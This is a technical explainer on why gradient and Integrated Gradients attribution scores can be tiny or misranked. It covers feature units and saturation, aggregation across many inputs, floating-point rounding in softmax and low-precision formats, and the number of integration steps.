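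Affine scale invariance applies to two versions of one function, but normalising the data before training can produce a different function. Butler and colleagues say that any change in the attributions comes from this effect on training. Their model suited the demonstration because it has a separate length scale for each feature, which sets how far the feature must move before the prediction changes much. Multiplying a feature and its length scale by the same number gives exactly the same model. A neural network trained on income in dollars may never learn to use income as well as one trained on z-scores. IG will then correctly report different attributions for the two networks.

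### Simulated data with known effects

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, measured how preprocessing affects attributions when the right answers are known. They generated an outcome by adding up separate effects of independent features, plus random noise:

Y = β₀ + β₁g(X₁) + … + βₚg(Xₚ) + noise

The function g was linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous. Small ReLU networks were trained on the data, and for each feature, the attributions over 1,000 test cases were correlated with the true effects, βᵢg(xᵢ). The main comparison used 12 equally strong features and 200 repetitions.

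For numerical features, the plain gradient did badly whether the inputs were raw values, z-scores, or values divided by the largest absolute value. This is unavoidable for a linear effect, because the slope is the same in every test case while the effect changes with the feature's value. The slight variation in the network's slopes is then only fitting error.

Gradient × input did nearly as well as the best methods when effects were linear. It was worse and less stable when effects were non-linear, especially on data whose average was not zero. IG with the average input as its baseline remained accurate under all three kinds of scaling. With z-scores, most methods other than the plain gradient agreed. Koenen and Wright conclude that much of the reported disagreement between attribution methods comes from their baselines.

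These results concern each feature's zero point much more than its units. The features had means between −2 and 2 but variances between 0.9 and 1.1, so the raw data was already on a nearly uniform scale. A correlation calculated separately for each feature also can't detect that all of a feature's scores are a thousand times too small. The study therefore doesn't show that raw gradients can be compared safely when one column is in dollars and another in years.

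The plain gradient did worse on categorical features, where its correlations with the true effects were often negative. One-hot encoding turns a categorical feature into one column per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Koenen and Wright summed these columns' scores to get one score per feature. For the plain gradient, that sum describes how the model's output would change if every column rose at once, which doesn't correspond to any category.

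The plain gradient did much better at a different task. Koenen and Wright generated 20 features, of which only 10 affected the outcome, ranked them by absolute score in each test case and counted how many of the top 10 were relevant. The gradient separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly for linear effects and categorical features, even with little training data, and also did well with non-linear effects. Gradient × input and IG with an average baseline were less reliable. Gradient × input gives a relevant feature a tiny score in any test case where its value is close to zero, and IG does the same where the value is close to the feature's average, even though the slope is unchanged. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over many baselines, was the most reliable method overall when it used DeepLIFT's more elaborate rule for activation functions.

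A plain gradient can show which features a network uses without showing how much each contributed to a given prediction. It worked here because the features all had standard deviations near 1, so the raw gradients were almost standardised already. If one relevant feature had been an income in dollars, its gradient could easily have been smaller than those of the irrelevant features, which training rarely reduces to exactly zero.

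### The link to explained variance

Engineers who study large simulations have a theoretical reason for multiplying a derivative by a measure of the input's spread. In their field, sensitivity analysis, the total Sobol' index Sᵢ is the share of the output's variance that involves input i, alone or in combination with other inputs. Estimating it takes many runs of the simulation. Sobol' and Kucherenko proposed a cheaper quantity, which Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended to a wider class of inputs. It is the average squared derivative over the whole range of inputs:

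νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²]

The two quantities are related by an upper bound, given here in the form used by *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions* (2025):

Sᵢ ≤ Cᵢ × νᵢ / Var(f)

The Poincaré constant Cᵢ depends only on how input i is distributed. For a normal distribution it equals the variance σᵢ², so the numerator is the average square of the standardised gradient. For a uniform distribution Cᵢ is about 1.2 times the variance, so the numerator is about 1.2 times that average.

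If income and age in the loan model are normal and independent, the variance of the log-odds is 0.6² + 0.75² = 0.9225. The bound on each input's share of this variance is 39 per cent for income and 61 per cent for age. Because the model is linear, these are also the exact shares.

For other models, the bound is useful mainly for ruling features out, because a feature whose bound is close to zero contributes almost nothing to the variance. *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) describes this kind of screening as a way to avoid estimating every Sobol' index. A large bound doesn't show that a feature contributes much. If x is a standard normal variable, the term 0.01 × sin(1000x) adds only 0.00005 to the variance of the output, but its average squared derivative is 50.

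The guarantee also requires an average over many inputs. Standardising corrects for units but not for saturation, so in the earlier example with a saturated sigmoid, the standardised gradient at a = 2 would still be tiny, although the slope nearer to a = 0 is as high as 2.5. An average over the dataset would include any such steep points in the data, but the gradient at a = 2 alone can't rule the feature out.

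### Skewed, binary and correlated features

A few extreme values can dominate a standard deviation. Suppose that one loan applicant in a thousand earns $4 million, while the others have an average income of $60,000 and a standard deviation of $30,000. The standard deviation for the whole group is about $128,000. This raises the standardised gradient for income from 0.6 to 2.6, well above the 0.75 for age, even though the model and 99.9 per cent of the applicants are unchanged. A more robust measure of spread, such as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, would hardly change. The variance bound can also fail for such data. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) notes that some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite Poincaré constant, and studies versions of the bound that weight the derivative differently at different points.

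The standard deviation of a feature that is either 0 or 1 depends on how common the 1s are. If 1 per cent of patients carry a mutation, it is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.1. A mutation that raises the log-odds of a disease by 3 therefore has a standardised gradient of only 0.3. That value reasonably describes the whole population, in which the mutation explains few of the differences between patients, but it is badly misleading for a carrier, whose log-odds are raised by the full 3.

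Gradients have another weakness for binary features. A patient either has a mutation (1) or doesn't (0), but the gradient describes a small change, such as from 1 to 0.99. Training constrains the network's output at 0 and at 1 but not the slope at either point. Koenen and Wright suspect this explains the strong negative correlations they found for binary features, where the slope tended to be smaller at the value with the larger effect. Switching the feature from 1 to 0 measures the change directly and takes one extra forward pass.

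Correlated features can have large standardised gradients that almost never act separately. Suppose a model uses a patient's weight this month, a, and last month, b, as z-scores with a correlation of 0.99:

f = 5a − 5b

Both standardised gradients have size 5, but the standard deviation of f is only 0.71 because the two weights nearly always rise and fall together and their effects cancel. A gradient holds every other feature fixed, so it describes a patient whose weight changed by a full standard deviation in a month. For this model, the difference a − b would be a better feature to score. Koenen and Wright's simulations had no correlated features, so their good results for the plain gradient don't extend to this case.

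### Many inputs sharing one output

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three channels. If the output is 1 higher for the photograph than for the baseline, by completeness the IG scores sum to 1, and their average is 1/150,528, or 6.6e-6. Doubling the height and width of the photograph divides the average by four, to 1.7e-6, even if the picture and the prediction stay the same. The plain gradient doesn't satisfy completeness, but it can also shrink as the number of inputs grows. For a function that returns the average of all 150,528 values, every slope is 6.6e-6.

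Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not their individual sizes, so a small average doesn't mean that the typical score is small. If 75,314 values score +0.01 and the other 75,214 score −0.01, the total is also 1 and the average is still 6.6e-6, but the magnitude of every score is about 1,500 times the average.

When all the inputs are of one kind, dilution reduces their scores by roughly the same factor. If each pixel becomes four identical pixels that share its score equally, every score falls to a quarter and the order of the regions stays the same. Dilution can distort the ranking when a network takes inputs of different kinds. Suppose a network answers a 20-word question about a photograph, and the photograph accounts for 0.9 of the output difference and the question for 0.1. The average word scores 0.005 and the average pixel value 0.000006. A list of the top 20 inputs could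 consist entirely of words, although the photograph contributed nine times as much as the question.

Adding up the scores within each group solves this problem, because the group totals still satisfy completeness. For a single photograph with an output difference of 1, the average score depends on the size of the groups:

| Features | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 150,528 | 6.6e-6 |
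| Pixels, channels summed | 50,176 | 2.0e-5 |
| Patches of 16 by 16 pixels | 196 | 0.0051 |
| Whole photograph | 1 | 1 |

When groups of inputs differ in size, their total and average attributions can rank them differently. If an image has 10,000 sky pixels that score 2e-5 each and 100 bird pixels that score 2e-4 each, the sky's total is 0.2 and the bird's is 0.02. The sky contributed ten times as much to the output, although the bird contributed more per pixel. A user who reports only the averages would rank the bird first and leave out the sky's larger total.

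Lundstrom and colleagues used totals over a region to find the internal units behind one part of an attribution map. In a photograph of two traffic lights, most of the IG scores lay on or around the right-hand one. They drew a box around that light and ranked the units in one convolutional layer by how much of the box's total passed through them. When they switched off the top 1 per cent, the scores moved to the left-hand light and the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. When they ranked the units by the whole image's total instead, switching off the top 1 per cent scattered the scores and lowered the confidence to 0.939. This was a single photograph, but it shows that the choice of region can determine which units rank highest.

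### Signed sums and norms

In a language model, a gradient method scores every entry of a token's embedding, and the user must combine these scores into one number per token. Positive and negative scores can cancel in a signed sum, but not in a norm such as the sum of absolute values or the Euclidean length. The two methods can rank tokens in opposite orders, as with these four-entry vectors of gradient × input scores.

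| | Scores | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.5, −0.5, 0.4, −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.87 |
| Token B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The signed sum estimates the effect of setting the token's whole embedding to zero, so it is the natural choice for estimating what removing the token would do. It also preserves completeness when the scores come from IG. Token A ranks first by either norm because its individual entries have large effects, but those effects largely cancel when the whole token is removed. A norm also has no sign, so it can't distinguish a token that supports the prediction from one that opposes it. However, if the vector goes straight into layer normalisation, the signed sum cancels for every token, and a norm is the safer choice.

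The size of the result also depends on how the scores are combined. If an embedding has 768 entries that each score 0.001 in absolute value, with random signs, the absolute values add up to 0.77 and the Euclidean length of the score vector is 0.028. The signed sum is typically about 0.03 in either direction, and may be much closer to zero. A threshold chosen for one of these measures won't work for the others.

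With plain gradients, a signed sum is harder to justify because it measures the effect of raising every entry of the embedding by the same amount, a direction that usually has no particular meaning. The length of the gradient vector is easier to interpret because it is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the embedding moves.

For a pixel's colour channels, the sum of the slopes and the length of the gradient vector are both meaningful. If the slopes are 0.3 for red, −0.3 for green and 0 for blue, the sum is zero because brightening all three channels equally leaves the output unchanged. The length is 0.42, which reflects that making the pixel redder and less green would still raise the output.

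## What floating-point arithmetic does to small gradients

Saturation, normalisation and units would shrink gradients even in exact arithmetic. Computers also round almost every result, which can change the order of the scores. This usually happens when two nearly equal numbers are subtracted, as in the earlier example with seven digits. A score of 1e-9 is not evidence that rounding has changed the order, because most networks run in number formats that store 1e-9 with about the same relative precision as 1.

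### Range and precision

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two, with a sign, a fraction that holds the significant digits and an exponent that sets the magnitude. More exponent bits extend the range, and more fraction bits narrow the gaps between neighbouring numbers.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Smallest normal number | Smallest number above 0 | Gap just above 1 |
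|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 6.1e-5 | 6.0e-8 | 0.00098 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 1.2e-38 | 9.2e-41 | 0.0078 |
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 1.2e-38 | 1.4e-45 | 1.2e-7 |
| float64 | 11 | 52 | 2.2e-308 | 4.9e-324 | 2.2e-16 |

Normal numbers have their full set of significant digits. Below the smallest normal number, the gaps between neighboring numbers stop shrinking, so smaller numbers have fewer significant digits. Anything under half the smallest positive number rounds to 0, which is called underflow.

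Float32 stores 1e-9 with a relative error of at most 6e-8, and bfloat16 stores it with an error of at most 0.4 per cent. In float16, 1e-9 becomes 0. Float16 can store a score of 1e-5 with an error of up to 0.3 per cent, unless the processor replaces everything below float16's normal range with 0, as some do. Scores of 1e-7, 1.2e-7 and 1.4e-7 all become 1.2e-7 in float16, so their order is lost even though none of them becomes 0. If software computes the length of a gradient vector in float16, every slope below about 1.7e-4 contributes nothing because its square underflows to 0.

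Bfloat16 can represent gradients more than thirty orders of magnitude smaller than float16 can, although *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) describes bfloat16's range as slightly wider. Range also matters for training. *8-bit Numerical Formats for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that a translation model's gradients with respect to activations needed at least 5 exponent bits to match the results of float32.

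When results stay within the normal range, each multiplication adds a relative error of at most half the gap between 1 and the next larger representable number. A hundred multiplications in float32 therefore leave a relative error of about 6e-6 at worst, so scaling all the gradients by a common factor of 1e-9 barely reduces their accuracy.

Subtraction is different. If a and b each have a relative rounding error of up to u, the relative error of their difference can be as large as

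u × (|a| + |b|) / |a − b|

In float32, u is 6e-8, so if a and b are close to 1 and differ by 1e-5, the error in their difference can reach 1.2 per cent. In bfloat16, u is 0.0039, and the error can be nearly 800 times the correct difference. This loss of accuracy is called cancellation. It often accompanies small scores because the difference between two nearly equal numbers is small compared with either of them. But a score of 1 is just as unreliable if it is the difference between two numbers near 100,000.

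Cancellation can also occur inside a single activation function. Software usually computes the slope of a sigmoid from its stored output s, as s(1 − s). The correct slope is 2.1e-9 at inputs of both −20 and 20. The formula gives this value at −20, but at 20, s rounds to 1 in float32 and the computed slope is exactly 0. For the earlier function sigmoid(10a) + 0.01b at a = 2, float32 software would compute a gradient of 0 for a instead of 2.1e-8.

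### When the probability rounds to 1

Softmax has the same weakness, with worse consequences for the ranking. The standard implementation, described in the UXL Foundation's *Softmax* documentation page for a library of neural-network operations, first subtracts the largest logit from every logit. If the explained class has the largest logit, its exponential becomes 1, and the software computes p as 1 divided by 1 + exp(−L), where L is again the log-odds.

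Just below 1, float32 numbers are 6e-8 apart, so p rounds to exactly 1 when 1 − p is less than 3e-8, which happens at log-odds above about 17.3. The standard implementation reaches 1 slightly earlier, at about 16.6, because its denominator is just above 1, where the gaps are twice as wide, and so rounds to 1 sooner.

In the backward pass, software starts with the slope gᵢ of the chosen output with respect to each probability pᵢ, and computes the slope with respect to each logit zᵢ:

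∂f/∂zᵢ = pᵢ (gᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼgⱼ)

In this formula, j runs over all the classes, including the explained one. The programming guide for Ascend AI chips gives the formula in this form, while PyTorch's code, in a copy hosted by Android, multiplies out the bracket. Flax's *Source code for jax._src.nn.functions* gives JAX's corresponding rule for forward-mode derivatives. The UXL Foundation specifies that the backward pass uses the stored probabilities, so it cannot recover digits that the forward pass rounded away.

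To explain the probability of class k, software sets gₖ to 1 and every other g to 0. The slope for class k's logit is then pₖ(1 − pₖ), and the slope for the logit of any other class j is −pⱼpₖ. If pₖ has rounded to 1, the slope for class k's logit is 0. But float32 can represent a pⱼ of 1e-8, so the slope for class j's logit stays nonzero. The feature gradient becomes −Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ, summed over the other classes, with no term for class k's logit.

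In the earlier gazelle example, feature A was the slender legs that gazelles share with impalas, and feature B was the shape of the horns. With the same slopes and rivals, the gradients of the gazelle probability are as follows:

| Log-odds | Exact A | Exact B | Float32 A | Float32 B | Float32 order by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.36e-5 | 8.63e-5 | 1.37e-5 | 8.63e-5 | B, A |
| 16 | 3.4e-8 | 2.1e-7 | 5.4e-8 | 2.2e-7 | B, A |
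| 18 | 4.6e-9 | 2.9e-8 | −4.1e-8 | 1.4e-8 | A, B |

At log-odds of 16, the score for the legs is 60 per cent too large. At 18, it is nine times too large, has the wrong sign and ranks first. Nothing has underflowed, because every number in the table is more than thirty orders of magnitude above the smallest float32 can represent. Sorting the absolute values gives a clear ranking that does not reveal the error.

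Lee and Chandrakasan studied a one-step attack that failed on confident predictions, even though it uses only the signs of the slopes. The wrong sign may also explain this failure. The attack followed the gradient of the loss, which has the same problem because PyTorch's backward formula for the logarithm of softmax converts log p back into p and subtracts, so the term for the correct class again becomes 0.

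The whole gradient becomes zero only when the rivals' probabilities also underflow, which happens at log-odds of about 104 in float32. At log-odds between about 17 and 104, the software returns nonzero scores that reflect only the rivals.

In formats with fewer fraction bits, p rounds to 1 at much lower log-odds. If software stores the probabilities in bfloat16, any p above 0.998 (log-odds of 6.2) becomes 1. In float16, the limit is about 0.9998 (log-odds of 8.3). Attention weights also come from a softmax, and JAX's attention code always converts the scores to float32 before applying the softmax.

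### Zero gradients in attacks on classifiers

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran a gradient-based adversarial attack on a network trained on CIFAR-10. For the images it classified correctly, out of 1,000 test images, almost every entry in the gradient of the loss was 0. They then divided all the logits by 10, 100 or 1,000, which doesn't change any predicted class, and this restored gradients that the attack could use.

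The result shows that these zeros did not come from saturated units earlier in the network, because dividing the logits by a constant can't restore a gradient that an earlier layer has blocked. If the network ran in float32, gradients that are zero almost everywhere also suggest log-odds of around 100 or more, since the rivals' terms would otherwise not have underflowed to zero.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the best constant. They multiply all the logits by c and bound the relative error of the most important term in the gradient:

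relative error ≤ ε / (c × (1 − p) × |∇z₂ − ∇z₁|)

Here p is the top class's probability after the multiplication, z₁ and z₂ are the two largest original logits, and ε is the largest rounding error, taken to be 2⁻¹⁰ for 16-bit numbers, 2⁻²³ for 32-bit and 2⁻⁵² for 64-bit. A fixed ε is reasonable for 1 − p when p is close to 1, because the rounding error in p doesn't shrink as 1 − p does. It would greatly overstate the error in a small number produced by multiplication.

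A large c makes 1 − p tiny, and a small c shrinks the gradient directly, so the best value is in between. With two classes, c × (1 − p) is largest when the scaled logits differ by about 1.28, which gives a probability of 0.78. If the original logits differ by 20, choosing c this way raises c × (1 − p) from 2e-9 to 0.014. Yu and his co-authors recalculate c before every step of an attack.

On a CIFAR-10 network that appears to be the one Croce and Hein used, an attack on the ordinary loss left 79.12 per cent of images correctly classified, while an attack on the scaled loss left 40.12 per cent. Attacking the unscaled logit difference, which bypasses softmax, left 40.07 per cent. On every other network in the comparison, scaling changed the result by less than 4 percentage points. Severe vanishing was therefore rare among these networks, but they were trained to resist attacks, which tends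 to make a classifier less confident. Attack success is also only an indirect measure of gradient accuracy.

As described earlier, though, dividing the logits can change the correct attribution ranking when there are more than two classes.

### Remedies and their limits

Explaining the log-odds instead of the probability also removes the rounding problem in softmax. In the gazelle example, the horns then rank first no matter how confident the network is, and the scores have only ordinary float32 rounding error.

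The calculation has to start from the logits. PyTorch has a function that converts a probability p to log-odds, but its backward formula divides by p(1 − p), which is zero once p has rounded to 1. With its optional safety margin set, the function returns a gradient of 0 instead.

Log-odds still depend on a subtraction between classes. If a feature raises every logit by about 1,000 per unit, and the explained class's logit by only 0.001 more than the others, rounding those gradients to float32 can cause an error of about 6 per cent in their difference. Using log-odds also doesn't correct rounding errors from earlier layers.

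Float64 reduces both kinds of error, since its gaps near 1 are about 500 million times narrower than those of float32. It only postpones the softmax problem, because p still rounds to 1 at log-odds of about 37. The user must convert the weights and the input to float64 before repeating the forward and backward passes. Converting finished float32 scores to float64 does not make them more accurate. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) checks attention gradients against float64 calculations that start from the already rounded bfloat16 values. This check measures the error of the attention calculation but leaves out any error already in those values.

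Loss scaling, a common technique in 16-bit training, deals only with underflow. The user multiplies the output by a large constant before the backward pass and divides the gradients by it afterwards. In float16, a gradient of 1e-9 would become 0, but with a factor of 65,536 it becomes 6.6e-5, which is within the normal range. The division must take place in float32, or the result will underflow. The factor can't be arbitrarily large, because float16 overflows above 65,504, and a factor of 65,536 makes even a gradient of 1 overflow.

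Scaling cannot restore digits lost to cancellation. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so the same digits cancel. In the gazelle example at log-odds of 18, scaling by about a million turns the incorrect float32 scores into −0.043 and 0.014. These look like normal gradients, but the legs still rank first.

### Language models in low precision

Many language models run in bfloat16, where rounding inside the network can change the gradient regardless of which output the user is explaining. In *More Bits Won't Fix It*, Lee (2026) compared gradients in bfloat16 and float32 while fine-tuning Gemma-4 with LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to the network's weights. Lee measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. On prompts with CT scans, the similarity in the 12-billion-parameter model was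 at least 0.98 in the upper half of the layers but about 0.01 in the lowest third.

Long prompts caused the same disagreement without images. In the lowest layers, the median similarity was about 0.7 for text prompts of 200 to 350 tokens, 0.48 at about 730 tokens and −0.13 at about 2,260. The effect varies between models. For Qwen3.8-27B, similarity stayed between 0.67 and 0.93 on the CT prompts.

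These errors came from the forward pass. When Lee ran the backward pass in float32 on activations from a bfloat16 forward pass, the result almost exactly matched the all-bfloat16 gradient. Lee then added random noise to the activations of a float32 run on image prompts. Relative noise of 1e-6 made no difference, but noise of 1e-4 lowered the similarity below 0.9 in 7 of 10 runs. The bfloat16 activations typically differed from the float32 ones by about 1 per cent. So neither loss scaling nor a more precise backward pass alone can help.

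Lee's main comparison used weight gradients, but the activation gradients used in component attributions also diverged. On image prompts, their similarity fell from 0.96 at layer 21 to 0.2 at layer 17. A low similarity doesn't mean every token's rank is wrong, because a few large entries can dominate the measure. On one prompt, a dark patch near the edge of an image accounted for 54 per cent of the squared length of the gradient at layer 11.

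*How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (Lu and Ni, 2026) traced errors in Qwen3-8B to the backward pass by comparing weighted sums of squared weight gradients in bfloat16 and float32. For a typical text the sums agreed, but for at most 8 of 1,280 texts the bfloat16 sum was more than ten times too large, and for one it was up to 1,582 times too large. In one set of 512 texts, a handful of such outliers made the average about four times too large. Using float32 for the lower half of the backward pass removed about 98 per cent of the error in the gradients that reached the bottom layers. However, the source of the error differs between models, so repeating the whole calculation in float32 is safer than repeating only the backward pass.

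Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, creates a different problem. Rounding the weights changes the function the network computes, so an attribution can be correct for the quantised model and still differ from the original model's. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, applied IG to five language models on yes-or-no questions and counted the neurons that scored above 80 per cent of the highest score. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit weights lowered the count from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B but raised it from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2. The counts don't measure whether the same neurons stayed at the top, and they could change only because the highest score changed.

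Rounding can also hide small effects from methods that don't use gradients. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that rounding GPT-2's weights and activations to an 8-bit format made activation patching much less accurate at identifying circuits. The format's smallest positive number is 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002 (the paper gives its smallest step as 2⁻⁶, which is actually its smallest normal number). Smaller effects can become 0, and a small activation can disappear when the network adds it to a large one. Keeping only the component under test in float32 improved accuracy by more than 40 per cent over 8-bit rounding throughout.

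## Averaging gradients along a path

Many of the tiny gradients described so far arise because a gradient measures the slope only at the input, where the output may already have levelled off. Integrated Gradients (IG) averages the gradients at many points on a path from a baseline to the input, so it can include the part of the path where the output was still changing. This often corrects the ranking of saturated features. But IG can also fail, because gradients from parts of the path where the output hardly changes can outweigh those from the part where most of the change happens.

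### The calculation step by step

The IG formula contains an integral, which software approximates with a sum over m points:

1. Choose the output f, the baseline x′ and the number of steps m.
2. Divide the straight line from x′ to the input x into m equal steps and find the midpoint of each, x′ + αₖ(x − x′), where αₖ = (k − ½)/m.
3. Compute the gradient of f at every midpoint.
4. Average the m gradients, feature by feature.
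5. Multiply each feature's average by its distance from the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
6. Add up the scores and compare the total with f(x) − f(x′).

Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to show why the gradient at the input isn't enough. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an IG score of 1, which equals the whole change in output.

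A sum over a few points may or may not reach this value:

| Points used | Average slope | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input only | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Right-hand ends of 4 steps | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right-hand ends of 200 steps | 0.495 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Midpoints of 4 steps | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) gives the IG score for this function as 2. That is the distance times the slope on the rising half, which leaves the flat half out of the average.

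IG also corrects the reversed ranking from the earlier example, sigmoid(10a) + 0.01b at a = 2, b = 1. With a baseline of zero and ten midpoints, a scores 0.499 and b scores 0.01, nearly equal to the effects of removing them.

### What completeness says about size

By completeness, IG scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they are in units of output and each can be compared with the total. A score of 1e-5 is a tenth of the total if the output changed by 1e-4, but a millionth of it if the output changed by 10. A plain gradient has no such total to compare it with. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the total is approximately f(x) and easier to interpret.

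If the model's outputs at the input and the baseline are nearly equal, the scores add up to a tiny total, however well the method works. Suppose a model gives a patient a 99 per cent chance of being healthy, and the baseline, an average patient, also gets 99 per cent. The scores then add up to zero, even though the prediction is confident, because they explain only the difference between this patient's prediction and the average patient's.

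Individual scores can be large even when their sum is small. For f = a − b at a = b = 1, with a baseline of zero, the scores are 1 and −1. Summing the absolute scores distinguishes this case, where the features matter but their effects cancel, from one where every score is small.

The choice of output can also make the total small. If a class has a probability of 1e-8 at the baseline and 1e-5 at the input, the scores for the probability add up to about 1e-5, while those for the log-odds add up to about 6.9. The two sets of scores may rank the features differently because the softmax factor varies along the path.

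### The convergence delta

The comparison in step 6 gives the convergence delta:

delta = Σᵢ IGᵢ − (f(x) − f(x′))

The delta would be zero with an exact integral and exact arithmetic. The attribution library Captum can return it along with the scores, and its documentation advises using more steps if the delta is large. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, suggest judging its size relative to the output. They used 500 points for an image classifier, and the summed scores closely followed the change in output.

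Captum's documentation applies IG to two inputs of a toy network and reports deltas of 2.4e-7 and −4.8e-7. These are rounding errors. The scores add up to −3.1 and −5.4, and the gaps between neighbouring float32 numbers of those sizes are 2.4e-7 and 4.8e-7, so each total is off by one gap. The network's first layer has no bias and the baseline is zero, so the same ReLUs stay active along the whole path and the gradient never changes. One step would therefore have been as accurate as fifty, so the example doesn't test the integration.

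The same page gives an example of an integration error. Captum's version of conductance returned deltas of 0.063 and 0.108 for the hidden units of the toy network. Each delta is 2 per cent of the corresponding output difference and hundreds of thousands of times larger than the rounding errors.

Rounding also makes the delta less useful for checking tiny scores. If the outputs are around 5, float32 can't reliably bring the delta below about 5e-7, even when every score is perfect. A delta of that size is reassuring for scores of 0.1, but it can't confirm the order of two features that score 1e-9 and 2e-9.

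### Why a small delta isn't enough

The delta checks only the sum of the scores, and errors in individual scores can cancel. Take

f(a, b, c) = sigmoid(1000(a − 0.5)) − sigmoid(1000(b − 0.5)) + 0.01c

at a = b = c = 1, with a baseline of zero. Each sigmoid switches from 0 to 1 in a very short stretch around the middle of the path. The exact IG scores are 1, −1 and 0.01. With ten midpoints, the nearest points to the middle are at 0.45 and 0.55, where both sigmoids are flat, so the computed scores are 0, 0 and 0.01. The output difference is 0.01 and the scores add up to 0.01. The delta is zero, but the least important feature ranks first. Recomputing with a different number of steps would expose the error, provided that some of the new points fall within the short stretch.

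In a milder case from Captum's documentation, averaging IG over four copies of the input with slight random noise changes the first feature's score by 23 per cent, from −0.59 to −0.46. The deltas remain at 4.8e-7 or less because each noisy copy's scores add up correctly for that copy.

Even exact scores can depend on the path while their sum does not. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Guided Integrated Gradients* with closed paths that go from an image through two random points and back. Summed over all pixels and all three legs, the scores must come to zero because the output ends where it started. They argue that each pixel's own total should also be zero, and found that with IG it wasn't. The same happens with the function x₁x₂ on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then (1, 1) and back to (0, 0). The IG scores for the three legs are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (−½,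 −½), which add up to −½ for x₁ and ½ for x₂. These scores are exact, so calling the totals errors assumes that the correct attribution is an average over all possible paths, which is how Kapishnikov and colleagues define it.

### A result that depended on the number of steps

Averaging over too few steps can change both a single ranking and the conclusion of a study. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictitious characters with hidden preferences, such as how much a character cares about the noise of a washing machine. Only some versions of the model could then accurately report how heavily they weighted each attribute. The researchers wanted to know whether these versions used the same internal components for choosing and for reporting.

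They had added a small LoRA adapter to the model for each character. They scored each adapter's components once on the choices and once on the reports, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores. The similarity averaged 0.34 for 32 accurate versions and 0.08 for 32 inaccurate ones.

The scores came from a path that turned the adapter up from zero to full strength. The output was the KL divergence between the full-strength model's predictions and those of the partly adapted model, so the gradient at full strength is zero and a calculation at that end alone would have returned nothing. The main analysis used seven midpoints. Repeating it with fewer gave these differences between the two groups:

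| Steps | Difference in similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.36 |

With one step, the study would have found no clear difference between accurate and inaccurate models. With two or three steps the result is borderline, and with four or more the interval excludes zero by a wide margin. Atkinson and colleagues conclude that the estimate is stable from four steps. That seems right about whether a difference exists, but the size of the difference seems less certain, because it fell with every step added after the fourth. Seven steps is also well below the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for inputs.

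The jump between three and four steps suggests that the gradient changes sharply somewhere on the path. Hao's bracket-matching LSTM is probably an extreme case of the same problem, since IG returned only zeros for it. Zhang and Wang's correction for attribution patching also needed several steps when a patch was large.

### How the flat part of the path takes over

Adding steps makes the sum approach the exact integral, but the exact integral can itself be noisy. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much of an IG score comes from the part of the path where the output has nearly stopped changing. They found the first point α* at which the output had made 90 per cent of its total change, and computed IG separately for the steep part before that point and the flat part after it:

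steep partᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀^α* ∂f/∂xᵢ dα

flat partᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫_α*^1 ∂f/∂xᵢ dα

The two add up to the ordinary IG score. By completeness, the steep part's scores sum to 90 per cent of the output difference and the flat part's to 10 per cent. The results are averages over 2,500 ImageNet photographs, with the logit of the labelled class as the output:

| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
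|---|---|---|---|
| Position of α* | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Total absolute score, flat part ÷ steep part | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Cosine similarity, steep and flat parts | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
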